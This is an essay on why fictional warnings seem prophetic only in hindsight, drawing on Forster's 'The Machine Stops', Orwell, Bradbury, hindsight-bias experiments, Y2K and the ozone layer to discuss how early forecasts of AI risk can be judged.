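# Why warnings in fiction are recognised only in hindsight, and what this means for judging early forecasts of AI risk

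## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Writers of fiction have described dangerous inventions for at least two centuries, from the manufactured creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to the computers that turn on their makers in modern films. Readers sometimes call one of these stories prophetic, usually decades after it appeared, when something like the danger in it has arrived. The author may have seen further than other people. Alternatively, readers may recognise foresight only once they know what happened, and then see more of it than was there. Which explanation is right matters for judging current warnings and forecasts of harm from artificial intelligence (AI), because people have to judge them without knowing the outcome.

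### A story from 1909

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, each alone in a room, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music, medicine and conversation. Vashti, a lecturer, knows several thousand people but almost never meets one. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, calls her on a glowing plate that shows his face and asks her to visit him in person. He has climbed to the surface without a permit and seen the hills. Years later he tells her that the Machine is stopping. She laughs, and when her music starts to go wrong she thinks it is a coincidence. The defects spread and people get used to them, until the Machine fails everywhere at once and buries its inhabitants.

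Flaherty (2020), in *'The Machine Stops'*, argues that Forster conceived his story of the same name as a critique of a contemporary book, H. G. Wells's *A Modern Utopia*, which came out in instalments in 1904 and 1905.

We know almost nothing about how readers took the story in 1909. James Wallace Harris, in Classics of Science Fiction's *When Did E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" Become Science Fiction* (2020), looked for letters, reviews or diaries recording early readers' reactions to fiction of this kind and found none. The oldest reviews of Forster's story that he quotes date from 1928, when Forster reprinted it in a collection. The claim that nobody in 1909 saw its importance therefore rests on a lack of records, which we would also expect if a few subscribers to the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* had been deeply impressed and told their friends.

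Reactions in 1928 were mixed. The poet Edith Sitwell wrote to Forster that it was "the most tremendous short story of our generation", but her letter, reproduced in the Reading Experience Database, contains nothing about prediction. In The Spectator's *Hardy's Little Ironies* (1928), Rachel Annand Taylor wrote that the story "just fails to convince", because she thought most people were more capable of rebelling than Forster's characters. A Brooklyn reviewer wondered whether it was a travesty on birth control.

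Two American reviewers came much closer to the modern view. The reviewer in the *Hartford Courant* put the story among "prophetic fantasies" and remarked that daily life had already attained some of its wonders. He or she also compared it with the To-Day and To-Morrow books, a series of more than a hundred volumes of speculation about the future that Max Saunders describes in Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact*. The other reviewer, in Time's *Books*, pointed out that Forster had presupposed television and routine flying before either was a reality. Both saw foresight in the story before the internet existed, but they too were looking back, over nineteen years in which aeroplanes and television had arrived.

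Recognition did not then grow steadily. Alastair Benn, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, quotes one critic who in 1962 found it the "most tedious" of Forster's stories and another who in 1965 found it "too fanciful". Science fiction readers thought better of it. A science fiction anthologist reprinted it in 1950, and by 1973 it was in a volume of older stories that the Science Fiction Writers of America had chosen by vote.

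The story became famous as prophecy after the web arrived. John Adams, in *On becoming Vashti* (2006), nominated it as the most prescient work of science fiction and credited Forster with anticipating television, the internet, video conferencing, email, Amazon and Google. A Los Angeles Times columnist admired its "remarkable precision" in *A great author foresaw our discontent with the 'Internet of Things'* (2015). In the first weeks of the 2020 lockdowns, the physicist Sidney Perkowitz called Forster the prophet of a life of screens and deliveries in *Only Disconnect! A Pandemic Reading of E.M. Forster* (2020), published in Nautilus. Two months later Will Gompertz, in a BBC review also titled *The Machine Stops*, called the story "not simply prescient" but an astonishingly accurate account of lockdown. Juliet Forster, who had directed a stage version in York, told Charles Hutch Press, speaking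 of the absence of human contact in the play, that "the things that we laughed at in 2016" had become what everyone was trying to do.

Much in the story matches later life. People talk face to face across the world on a hand-held screen. Vashti lectures from her armchair to an audience in theirs, and after three minutes offline she returns to ringing bells and waiting questions. Forster also noticed that the screen did not carry nuances of expression and that people found it good enough. Half a sentence near the end mentions a machine that produces poetry, which a reader today would very likely count as a hit, though Adams did not list it as one in 2006.

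Much else in the story does not match reality. Nobody has moved underground to escape unbreathable air. Officials do not kill strong infants at birth, parents' duties do not end at birth, and people do not kiss an instruction manual and pray to it. The event in the title, the permanent failure of the whole system, has not happened either, and it is the harm the story is about.

A reader can score some details of Forster's story as either hits or misses. People in Vashti's world send messages by pneumatic post, which several cities already had in 1909, but Gompertz counts it as "a proto email or WhatsApp". Adams thought Forster was wrong, "or, perhaps, not yet right", on one crucial point, because hardly anyone in the story travels, whereas in 2006 people were travelling more than ever. In April 2020 the same detail would have counted as a hit, and a few years later, when the airports were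 full again, as a miss. Admirers disagree even about the central idea. The Los Angeles Times columnist saw confirmation everywhere that technology drives people apart, while Perkowitz thought Forster might be astonished at how well it can draw them together.

Paul March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, lists what adapters and critics have taken the story to be about: television screens in 1966, virtual reality and the web in the 1990s, gated communities in 2001, the limits of globalisation in 2010, lockdown in 2020 and climate change in 2021. This range is to the story's credit as literature but makes it less impressive as a prediction, because a text that fits so many different developments cannot have predicted any of them very specifically.

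### The argument in steps

Cases like Forster's have given rise to a general argument about foresight, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Some stories warned accurately of a danger, and readers at the time did not recognise them as accurate.
2. People who know an outcome overrate how foreseeable it was.
3. Readers choose the stories they call prophetic after the event, out of a far larger number that they have forgotten.
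4. A reputation for foresight is therefore weak evidence of foresight.
5. It follows that nobody can assess an early forecast of AI risk by the reputation of its author, or by whether it feels convincing or far-fetched.

Step 1 assumes that certain stories were accurate, but the people who call them accurate nearly always know what happened. If steps 2 and 3 are right, their judgement is weak evidence, and some of the neglected prophets may have been ordinary writers to whom later readers gave too much credit for foresight. The argument can be repaired, but only by measuring accuracy in a way that does not depend on whether later readers see a match between the story and the event.

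Step 5 is also a weaker claim than people sometimes think. It rules out two ways of judging a forecast but leaves others open, such as examining the forecaster's reasons or the results of their earlier forecasts.

### Three claims that can come apart

The argument combines three claims: one historical, one psychological and one epistemic (about what people can know). The historical claim is that sound warnings become generally accepted only years after they are made. The psychological claim is that people who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was, an effect that psychologists have measured in experiments and call hindsight bias. The epistemic claim is that before the outcome, people have only a limited ability to tell sound warnings from unsound ones.

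Late recognition, hindsight bias and the difficulty of early assessment could each occur without the others. A warning might be recognised late because of a small print run, for example, even if its readers' judgement is unbiased. Hindsight might distort memory even if everyone accepted the warning when it appeared, because people would remember the danger as more obvious than they had found it. Early assessment might be hard because the evidence is thin, even if readers are unbiased and recognise the warning promptly once better evidence arrives. The distinction matters for AI because the remedies differ. If warnings are being neglected, more people should read them, but that would not help a reader who cannot tell a good warning from a bad one.

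In one sense, the claim that people recognise warnings in fiction only in hindsight is trivially true, because nobody can confirm a prediction before it comes true. In a much stronger sense, it means that nobody ever takes an accurate warning in fiction seriously in advance. A single counterexample refutes that, and governments or the public have acted on some stories in time. "Usually" would be easier to defend than "only", but it is a claim about proportions, so supporting it would require counting the warnings people recognised early as well as the ones they missed.

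### Terms for judging a forecast

A *warning* is a statement that harm will or may follow unless something changes: "Replace that boiler or it will flood the kitchen." A *forecast* is a statement about the future with a date, and preferably a probability, that someone can later mark right or wrong: "There is a 30 per cent chance that the boiler fails before 1 March." A *scenario* is a connected account of how events might unfold, offered as possible or likely but not certain. For example, a hard frost might crack a pipe on a Sunday, when no plumber answers the telephone.

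The plumber's warning is a *false alarm* if the harm would not have happened even if nobody had acted. If the family ignores the warning and the boiler runs without trouble until summer, it was a false alarm, at least for that winter. If they buy a new boiler and the kitchen stays dry, they can't tell whether the warning was a false alarm. The same uncertainty applies to any warning that people heed.

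A *base rate* is how often something happens in a class of cases. If one boiler in ten of a given age fails in a winter, the base rate is 10 per cent, and a sensible householder starts from that figure before considering whether their own boiler sounds faulty. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* suggests that for every correct prediction in science fiction a dozen were wrong. Taken literally, that would be a base rate of about 8 per cent, though it is an informed impression rather than a count.

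The *likelihood ratio* measures how far a piece of evidence should move someone from the base rate. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose 60 per cent of boilers that are about to fail make a knocking noise, and so do 15 per cent of the rest. The ratio is 60 divided by 15, or 4. If one boiler in ten is about to fail, the odds of failure are 1 to 9 before any knocking is heard. Knocking multiplies those odds by 4, which makes them 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. If the other boilers knocked as often as the failing ones, the ratio would be 1 and the knocking would not change the odds.

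Forster's glowing plate is weaker evidence of special foresight than it looks. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, videophones had been common in the genre since the late nineteenth century, and one bibliographer cites eighteen stories of the period that anticipated television. A writer with no unusual foresight could easily have included one. Films about AI raise a similar problem. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) quotes an email from a filmmaker who complained that "No one seems to remember SkyNet", the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The same essay explains that such plots are common because stories need conflict. If screenwriters would invent murderous machines whether or not real ones were likely to be dangerous, the ratio is close to 1, and the films provide almost no evidence for or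 against the danger.

Lastly, *judgement before the event* uses only what people knew at the time, and *judgement after the event* comes from someone who knows what happened. In January the family can judge only from the knocking, the boiler's age and the plumber's opinion. In March a neighbour looks at the wet floor and says that anyone could have predicted it. Nearly all the praise of Forster as a prophet is judgement after the event. Taylor's complaint in The Spectator is judgement before the event, at least on the Machine's rule over people. She doubted that rule because human beings rebel, a reason that a reader in 1928 could have weighed without knowing how things would turn out.

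## What a story asserts when it warns

The argument about foresight starts from the claim that some stories accurately warned of a danger. Checking that claim requires first deciding what the story asserted. This is easy when a plumber says that a boiler will fail, but a novelist describes invented people in an invented world and may deny having claimed anything about the future.

### Authors who deny predicting

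In 1976 the American novelist Ursula Le Guin added an introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, her 1969 novel about a planet of androgynous people. It contains the best-known denial that science fiction makes predictions: "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." She wrote that people often describe science fiction as extrapolation, in which the author takes a present trend, strengthens it and extends it into the future. She compared this to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive, which nearly always gives them cancer. Strict extrapolation, she wrote, nearly always ends in the loss of liberty or the end of life. She offered her own book as a thought experiment meant to describe the present. She was observing that people are already androgynous in some respects, not predicting that they would become so.

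The critic Charles Elkins likewise held that science fiction "makes no propositions about the future". Le Guin was more careful in her introduction than its most quoted sentence suggests. She allowed that some science fiction does extrapolate, and she called the result a prediction. Anyone who uses her argument to excuse another author's misses has to show that the author, like her, was not extrapolating.

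Ray Bradbury, whose *Fahrenheit 451* (1953) is about firemen who burn books, put his denial differently, saying, "I was not predicting the future, I was trying to prevent it." His official website prints this sentence on a page headed *Ray's Predictions*, above a list that credits him with predicting smart homes, wireless earphones, cash machines and flat-screen televisions. The page also quotes his description of his fiction as "things that the writer believes are going to happen". In *What Science Fiction Teaches Us About Reality* (The Nation, 1953), he pictured the writer moving chess pieces and "trying to guess how man will play out the game". He later told an interviewer, in Ideastream's *The Father of Science Fiction*, that some of his "analysis of the future" in *Fahrenheit 451* had come true.

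Bradbury's denial is also logically weaker than Le Guin's. Someone who writes a book to prevent a future must think that future possible, and likely enough to be worth the effort, so they are already making a claim about what will happen if nobody listens.

Many readers treat stories as forecasts. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) credits the genre with a "formidable track record". Liu (2026), in *Why Science Fiction Can’t Predict the Future*, calls the record abysmal but concedes that plenty of authors embrace the role of prophet. Aldous Huxley was one of them, and boasted in 1958 that the prophecies in *Brave New World* were coming true much sooner than he had thought (Snowdon, *You Do Not Exist*, 2024).

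An author who accepts credit for correct predictions can hardly object when readers count the wrong ones. Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future* notes that Isaac Asimov, who denied having any gift for prophecy, wrote a story in which nobody would ever climb Everest. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit in 1953. Few readers would think less of Asimov for this, so they have no reason to admire a writer more because an invention happened to come true.

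### Four ways to read one story

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is a good test case because its title is a date and Orwell said a good deal about what he meant. In the novel, Britain belongs to one of three superstates that fight a permanent war. The ruling Party watches its members through two-way screens and rewrites old newspapers to agree with its latest claims. A reader may take the novel to mean that such a state will arise, that it could arise, that it will arise unless people change course, or that it already exists under another name.

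If the novel means that such a state will arise, readers can judge it by whether one has arisen by the date. On this reading Orwell was wrong, at least about Britain. Snowdon argues that he was too pessimistic about liberalism and too sure that totalitarianism would spread, and that the Party's anti-sex movement was almost the opposite of how the century went. The year was probably not a forecast, however. Snowdon thinks Orwell just needed a hero who was born near the end of the war and was about forty. Without a firm date, nothing can refute the forecast, because a defender can always reply that the state has not arisen *yet*, as Adams did about the people who stay at home in Forster's story.

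Orwell usually claimed only that a society like the one in his novel could arise. In a letter of 1948 that Snowdon quotes, he described his subject as a "possible state of affairs" after an atomic war that nobody wins, and the encyclopedia article *Nineteen Eighty-Four* quotes his belief "that something resembling it could arrive". One real case would prove such a claim, but the lack of one so far is very weak evidence against it. A reason why such a state could not work would be better evidence. Some critics have argued that no government could afford to spy on so many people. Snowdon answers with East Germany, whose secret police kept files on more than a third of the population. Even so, "could" covers everything from the unlikely to the near certain, so a householder who hears only that the boiler could fail learns nothing about whether to replace it.

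At a 1984 conference recorded in the Library of Congress' *George Orwell & Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1985), Orwell's biographer Bernard Crick summed up the novel's message as "It could happen, but need not", and quoted Orwell's own press statement: "Don't let it happen; it depends on each one of us." As a testable claim, this means that tyranny will follow unless people resist certain tendencies. If nobody resisted, tyranny would support the claim and continued freedom would count against it. If people resisted and stayed free, the outcome would fit a sound warning and a false alarm equally well.

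Nathan Scott, who spoke after Crick, thought it only half true that Orwell's novel was a warning and not a prophecy. In a 1947 article, Orwell had listed three possible futures. In the one he thought worst, fear of the atomic bomb prevents its use, and the world divides into two or three superstates that neither foreign enemies nor internal rebellions can overthrow. He built the novel around such superstates, although there they follow an atomic war. Scott thought that ordinary readers had not been wholly wrong to conclude that Orwell expected something very bad. Events turned out differently, and the Soviet Union collapsed from within in 1991.

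Much of the novel also described things that were already happening. Snowdon points out that in the Soviet Union children informed on their parents, and officials removed the dead from photographs and rewrote the history of the revolution. A reader in 1949 could have checked this against the testimony of defectors without waiting for 1984. Because these practices already existed, describing them accurately did not take foresight, and a later resemblance shows that they lasted or came back.

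A story about the present can also match the future by accident. Scientific American's *Science Fiction* discusses a story that its writer published years before Facebook, about a research centre that spreads false ideas through the internet and the news media. He says that he was parodying a culture of fad diets and alien abductions, and that he foresaw nothing.

To test a story fairly, people have to choose between these readings before they look at the outcome. A novelist's admirers fail to do this when they call every match a prediction and every mismatch a mere warning. Orwell caught the American writer James Burnham, from whom he took the idea of the three superstates, doing something similar. Burnham had argued in 1941 that Hitler and Stalin would combine against the capitalist countries and not fight each other. Germany invaded the Soviet Union a few months later, and Burnham wrote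 in later editions that the war confirmed his analysis.

Bradbury settled very late on what *Fahrenheit 451* was warning about. According to LA Weekly, he began saying in 2007 that the world had misunderstood the novel, and that it was about people enslaving themselves to screens, not government mind control. The novel does contain wall-sized televisions, so his reading has some basis in the text, but he offered it when screens were everywhere.

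### How detail makes a story convincing

A story is true as a whole only if every event in it happens, so adding a detail can never make the whole story more likely. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. For the whole story to have an even chance, each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely.

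People often judge a story more probable when it has more detail. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) reviews experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that show this. In one, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and asked 88 undergraduates to rank statements about her by probability. Of the students, 89 per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students seem to have judged the more detailed statement more probable because the added detail suited Linda.

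In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman used a bet to rule out the possibility that the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. They offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the front, so it could not turn up unless the shorter one did too. Starting from any given roll, the shorter sequence has a 0.82 per cent chance and the longer one 0.55 per cent. Yet 65 per cent of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the longer one, which looks more like what a mostly green die would produce.

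The 1983 paper also reports a test of professional forecasters at a congress. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same break in relations. The first group's average was 0.14 per cent and the second's was 0.47 per cent, so the extra event made the forecast seem more than three times as likely. The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, and a plot consists largely of such reasons.

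Tversky and Kahneman found that people make this mistake less often when they count cases instead of estimating percentages. They described a survey of men and asked what percentage had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About two thirds of people gave the second group the higher percentage. When asked how many men out of a hundred belonged to each group, only about a quarter gave the second group the higher number. A reader who imagines a hundred possible futures and asks how many contain every event in a novel will probably find its plot less plausible.

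Fiction writers have to be specific about things nobody could have known. Around 1900, Liu notes, some 40 per cent of American cars ran on steam, 38 per cent on electricity and 22 per cent on petrol. A novelist writing then would have had good reasons to fill the roads of 1950 with electric cars, but would have been wrong. Octavia Butler, in an essay in Vox Populi (2026), wrote that it takes "not many" combinations of unintended consequences and human reactions to produce a future that defies any obvious trend.

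### Fictional evidence

In a later essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected to using stories as evidence at all. He complained that people discussing AI bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if they were historical cases. A historical case is evidence about the world because it happened, but a screenwriter invents a film's events to hold an audience, so they are evidence mainly about screenwriters. Even viewers who reject a film's picture of the future may start from it and adjust it a little, and never consider futures unlike those in any film.

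John Cramer, a physicist and science fiction writer, explained in a 1990 passage quoted on Overcoming Bias why good storytelling conflicts with accurate prophecy. A story needs tension, which too powerful a technology would spoil. Its world has to resemble the present enough for readers to understand it. It also follows only a few characters, while thousands of people play key parts in a real technological revolution.

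Yudkowsky's objection applies equally to comforting stories. A film about a loyal robot is no evidence that robots will be loyal. But the objection does not apply to an argument that appears in a story. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), valued serious science fiction for its well-informed thought experiments and gave *Brave New World* as an example. He thought that vivid pictures of a possible loss help people see what they value. Readers can examine the reasoning in such a story, as Taylor did in 1928 when she doubted that people would submit to Forster's Machine. The plot adds no evidence for that reasoning, which would be just as strong in an essay.

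### A sound warning in a false story

The 11 per cent figure is the probability that the whole story comes true, but the harm it warns of may come about in some other way. Suppose a harm has five independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance. The chance of escaping all five is 0.9 to the power of five, or 59 per cent, so the harm is about 41 per cent likely. A novelist who dramatises one of these routes has a plot that is 90 per cent likely to be wrong, but may still be giving a sound warning. The same is true of AI scenarios that forecasters write as stories.

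Yudkowsky notes that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10 per cent chance, at least one of them is more likely than not to occur. He thinks human extinction in the next century is a risk of this type, because any one of several causes would be enough, but that a list of alternatives makes for "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy".

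People can spend too much on guarding against a single vivid threat. In one experiment, business students about to travel to Bangkok said what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average, they offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the entire trip, including the flights. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the American government did something similar when it guarded particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" and took resources from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

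Reassurances can be conjunctions too. If our safety depends on five independent safeguards all working, and each is 90 per cent reliable, the chance that all five work is 59 per cent. Yet an expert who explains all five may leave the audience feeling safer than one who only says the danger is small.

This defence of fictional warnings works only under certain conditions. If all five routes depend on the same doubtful assumption, they will tend to occur together or not at all, and the harm may be little more than 10 per cent likely. Each of the five estimates also needs its own support, and a novel about one route offers none for the other four. A very vague harm can come about in so many ways that a warning of it is almost certain to come true. "Technology will drive people apart" is that vague, which is partly why each generation of Forster's readers has seen it come true in a new way.

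### Warnings that defeat themselves

If Bradbury meant to prevent the future, as he said, then a warning that came true counts as a failure. The Teeming Brain's *The sad failure of Fahrenheit 451 to prevent the future* (2017) quotes a critic who pointed out that, by this standard, the novel "seems to have failed". Some of the successes on Bradbury's website would count as failures too. His real successes would be harms that never happened, which nobody can list.

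The American sociologist Robert K. Merton explained in 1936 that a prediction can undo itself, because making it public may change what people do. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate in fewer hands while the workers grew poorer. Socialist preaching helped workers to organise and bargain together, which slowed the process Marx had predicted. In 1948 Merton called such a forecast a suicidal prophecy and contrasted it with the self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a false rumour that a bank is insolvent can ruin the bank by causing depositors to rush to withdraw their money.

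Fiction may also have had effects of the second kind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction argues that the American government could never have spent so much on space flight if science fiction had not helped make people want it. In all these cases the outcome is a poor guide to whether the prediction was sound. The bank's collapse does not show that the rumour was true, nor does the rise of trade unions show that Marx was wrong about what would have happened without them.

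Jonas argued that when a technology might do irreversible damage, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He also thought it unjust to laugh at those who prophesied doom when things turn out less badly, because they spoke in order to prevent it and may deserve credit for having been wrong.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought this was not enough to make people act. In his view, people often know that a catastrophe is coming and still do not believe it, because something merely possible does not seem real until it happens. In a 2002 book he proposed "enlightened doomsaying", in which people treat the catastrophe as a fixed fact about the future and work back from it to the present. He liked a parable by Günther Anders in which Noah dresses in mourning for people who will die the next day. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark,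 so that Noah's prediction may become false.

If the catastrophe is fixed, nobody can prevent it. Dupuy tries to resolve this difficulty by leaving a small chance of an accident, so that the catastrophe remains part of the future even while people keep putting it off. His model is nuclear deterrence, in which the possibility of an accidental war keeps both sides careful. This may describe a useful frame of mind, but to adopt it, people must believe that something will happen when they have good reason to think it probably will not.

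Neither philosopher offers a way to tell a prophet who averted a disaster from one who imagined it. If a disaster proves the prophet right, and the prophet also gets credit when none occurs, no outcome can count against the warning. Yudkowsky quotes the essayist Nassim Taleb, who points out that the costs of a precaution are easy to add up, but it is hard to know whether the precaution worked or "just coincided with no particular accident".

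### Two disasters that did not happen

Telling an averted harm from a false alarm requires evidence about what would have happened if nobody had acted. For the year 2000 computer problem, some of that evidence comes from people who did very little to prepare. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would take 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by the usual estimates, to find and repair the faults. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the problem had been a hoax.

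The fault was real. In 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota was invited to join a kindergarten. In 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and more than 150 of them received incorrect results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

It is less clear that neglecting the Y2K bug would have led to a general breakdown. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late or spent far less than the United States and Britain, and they had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued from such comparisons that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that many organisations could have repaired faults as they appeared. The comparisons are imperfect, because some of the countries that did little depended less on computers, and all of them could use software that firms elsewhere had already repaired. Still, if neglect had been likely to bring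 a country to a halt, these countries should have had more trouble than they did. The repairs probably prevented many separate failures, some of them serious, but the warnings of general collapse look mostly like false alarms.

No such comparison was possible for the ozone layer, because all countries share one atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, destroying the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. We know this was not a false alarm because the harm had already begun when governments agreed to stop it. In 1985 British scientists reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. That same year, measurements from a research aircraft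 in the region showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction, rose. Chlorine levels later began to decline, and in 2016 Susan Solomon and colleagues reported the first signs that the Antarctic ozone was recovering.

It is less certain how much harm the treaty averted. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues ran a model of the atmosphere in which production of the gases kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the model, two thirds of the world's ozone had gone by 2065. That result depends on nobody acting in all that time, however bad the losses became, which is hard to believe.

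The chemists were right to warn of ozone loss, but they got important details wrong. They had expected a gradual loss, mostly high in the stratosphere, and by 1984 the US National Research Council had cut its estimate of the eventual global loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. The loss over Antarctica was far greater and occurred at a lower altitude. It came from reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which the models had left out. In 1984, a critic checking the 1974 account line by line could have made a good case that the danger was small, even though the hole was already opening every spring.

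## How knowing the outcome changes judgements of foresight

Knowing about the ozone hole makes that critic from 1984 look foolish, although the best estimates available that year supported the critic's view. Psychologists have been trying to measure this hindsight bias since the 1970s.

### The British and the Gurkhas

The research began with psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids, while the older British commanders had learned to fight on the plains.

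The students then divided 100 per cent among four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a last sentence stating how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group. The British won, so three of these groups read a false ending. In one run of the experiment, with 20 English-speaking students in each group, the average estimates were as follows.

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this was the ending |
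|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each ending seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened. The odds they gave a British victory rose from about 1:2 to about 4:3, as if they had received evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.6.

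Fischhoff repeated the test with other students, and with passages about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than students who weren't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The average likelihood ratio was about 2. The ratio was highest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which might matter for the stranger predictions in fiction. But part of that pattern could be an artefact, because when the students who weren't told the ending happen to guess low, the outcome looks unlikely and the ratio is high.

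Raising an estimate after the event can be reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth, in a companion study, imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue, and putting each one back. After two reds and two blues, the chance of blue on the next draw is 50 per cent. If that draw is blue, the observer has learned something about the urn and should raise the estimate, to 57 per cent if all mixtures were equally likely at the start. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won may likewise have learned something about mountain warfare. That knowledge is useful for planning the next campaign, but it leads to error when people use it to judge a commander who did not have it.

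Fischhoff's second experiment tested for that error. He gave 80 students the same passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. If they could ignore the ending, their answers should have matched those of students who had never read one. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported ending a higher probability than those students did. The average gap was 9.2 points, not much smaller than in the first experiment.

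The Gurkha war, the best-known example, hardly shows the effect in this experiment. Students who had read that the British won put the chance of that ending at 29.8 per cent, against 29.4 per cent for students who had read no ending. Students who had read two of the other endings gave them slightly lower figures than students who had read none. Yudkowsky writes in *Hindsight bias* (2007) that the students estimated what they would have predicted, and that every group rated its own ending substantially higher. For the Gurkha war, that happened only when Fischhoff asked students how likely each ending was, rather than what they would have predicted. Fischhoff attributed the weak result to chance. The evidence that people cannot ignore an ending comes mostly from the examples of the riot and the patients.

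To judge an author's foresight, a reader must work out what somebody else could have known. Fischhoff's third experiment comes closest to testing this task. He asked 94 students to guess how students at other universities, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending overestimated the others' foresight in 14 of 16 comparisons, and by 8.7 points on average.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had noticed the same thing in her study of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Readers of *The Machine Stops* probably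 do something similar now that video calls exist, treating the glowing plate as the point of the story and the execution of strong infants as a background detail.

Fischhoff and Beyth also studied real forecasts. In early 1972, just before President Nixon travelled to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower probabilities to events that had not. Quite a few of the events they had called impossible or extremely unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost none of these as having seemed unlikely.

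### Three forms of the bias

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) review this research and distinguish three forms of the bias. People may misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), as Nixon's observers did. They may come to think the event was inevitable ("It had to happen"). Or they may think it was foreseeable and that they foresaw it ("I knew it would happen"). Some experiments suggest that the three forms can vary separately, although Roese and Vohs consider the evidence sparse.

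Authors come to seem like prophets when readers believe that the event was foreseeable. Roese and Vohs define this as a belief about oneself, but Fischhoff's third experiment suggests that people can hold it about others too. Readers will attribute the resemblance between Forster's story and the isolation of 2020 to knowledge if they think the isolation was foreseeable in 1909, and to luck if they think nobody could have foreseen it. Believing that it was foreseeable also makes Forster's contemporaries look blind, because it implies that they could have known too. Misremembered forecasts, by contrast, have little to do with an author's reputation, because anyone can check the printed text. A sense of inevitability should even count against a prophet, since foreseeing what was bound to happen deserves little credit.

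### Why it happens

Fischhoff thought that people fit an outcome into what they already know as soon as they hear it, so easily that they do not notice. Facts that fit the outcome then come to mind more readily. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen, and their spontaneous thoughts about the company tended to fit the outcome they had heard. People who later try to recall their earlier opinion have to rely on memories that the outcome has already changed.

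People also look for causes, and Roese and Vohs conclude that the better the causal story, the greater the bias. Even a surprising outcome can produce it if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that people thinking about the future can see that many causes might lead to many results. When they look back, they consider only the result that occurred and underrate the role of chance. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where one could have got lost. A novel may strengthen the effect, because it supplies a finished story that leads from the author's world to something like the reader's. That is a guess, since the experiments used short factual passages.

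Hindsight bias also depends on how easily an explanation comes to mind. In several experiments, people who had to give two explanations of an outcome showed more bias than people who had to give ten. Two are easy to think of, and people seem to mistake that ease for a sign that the outcome was likely. The difference disappeared when the experimenters let people attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

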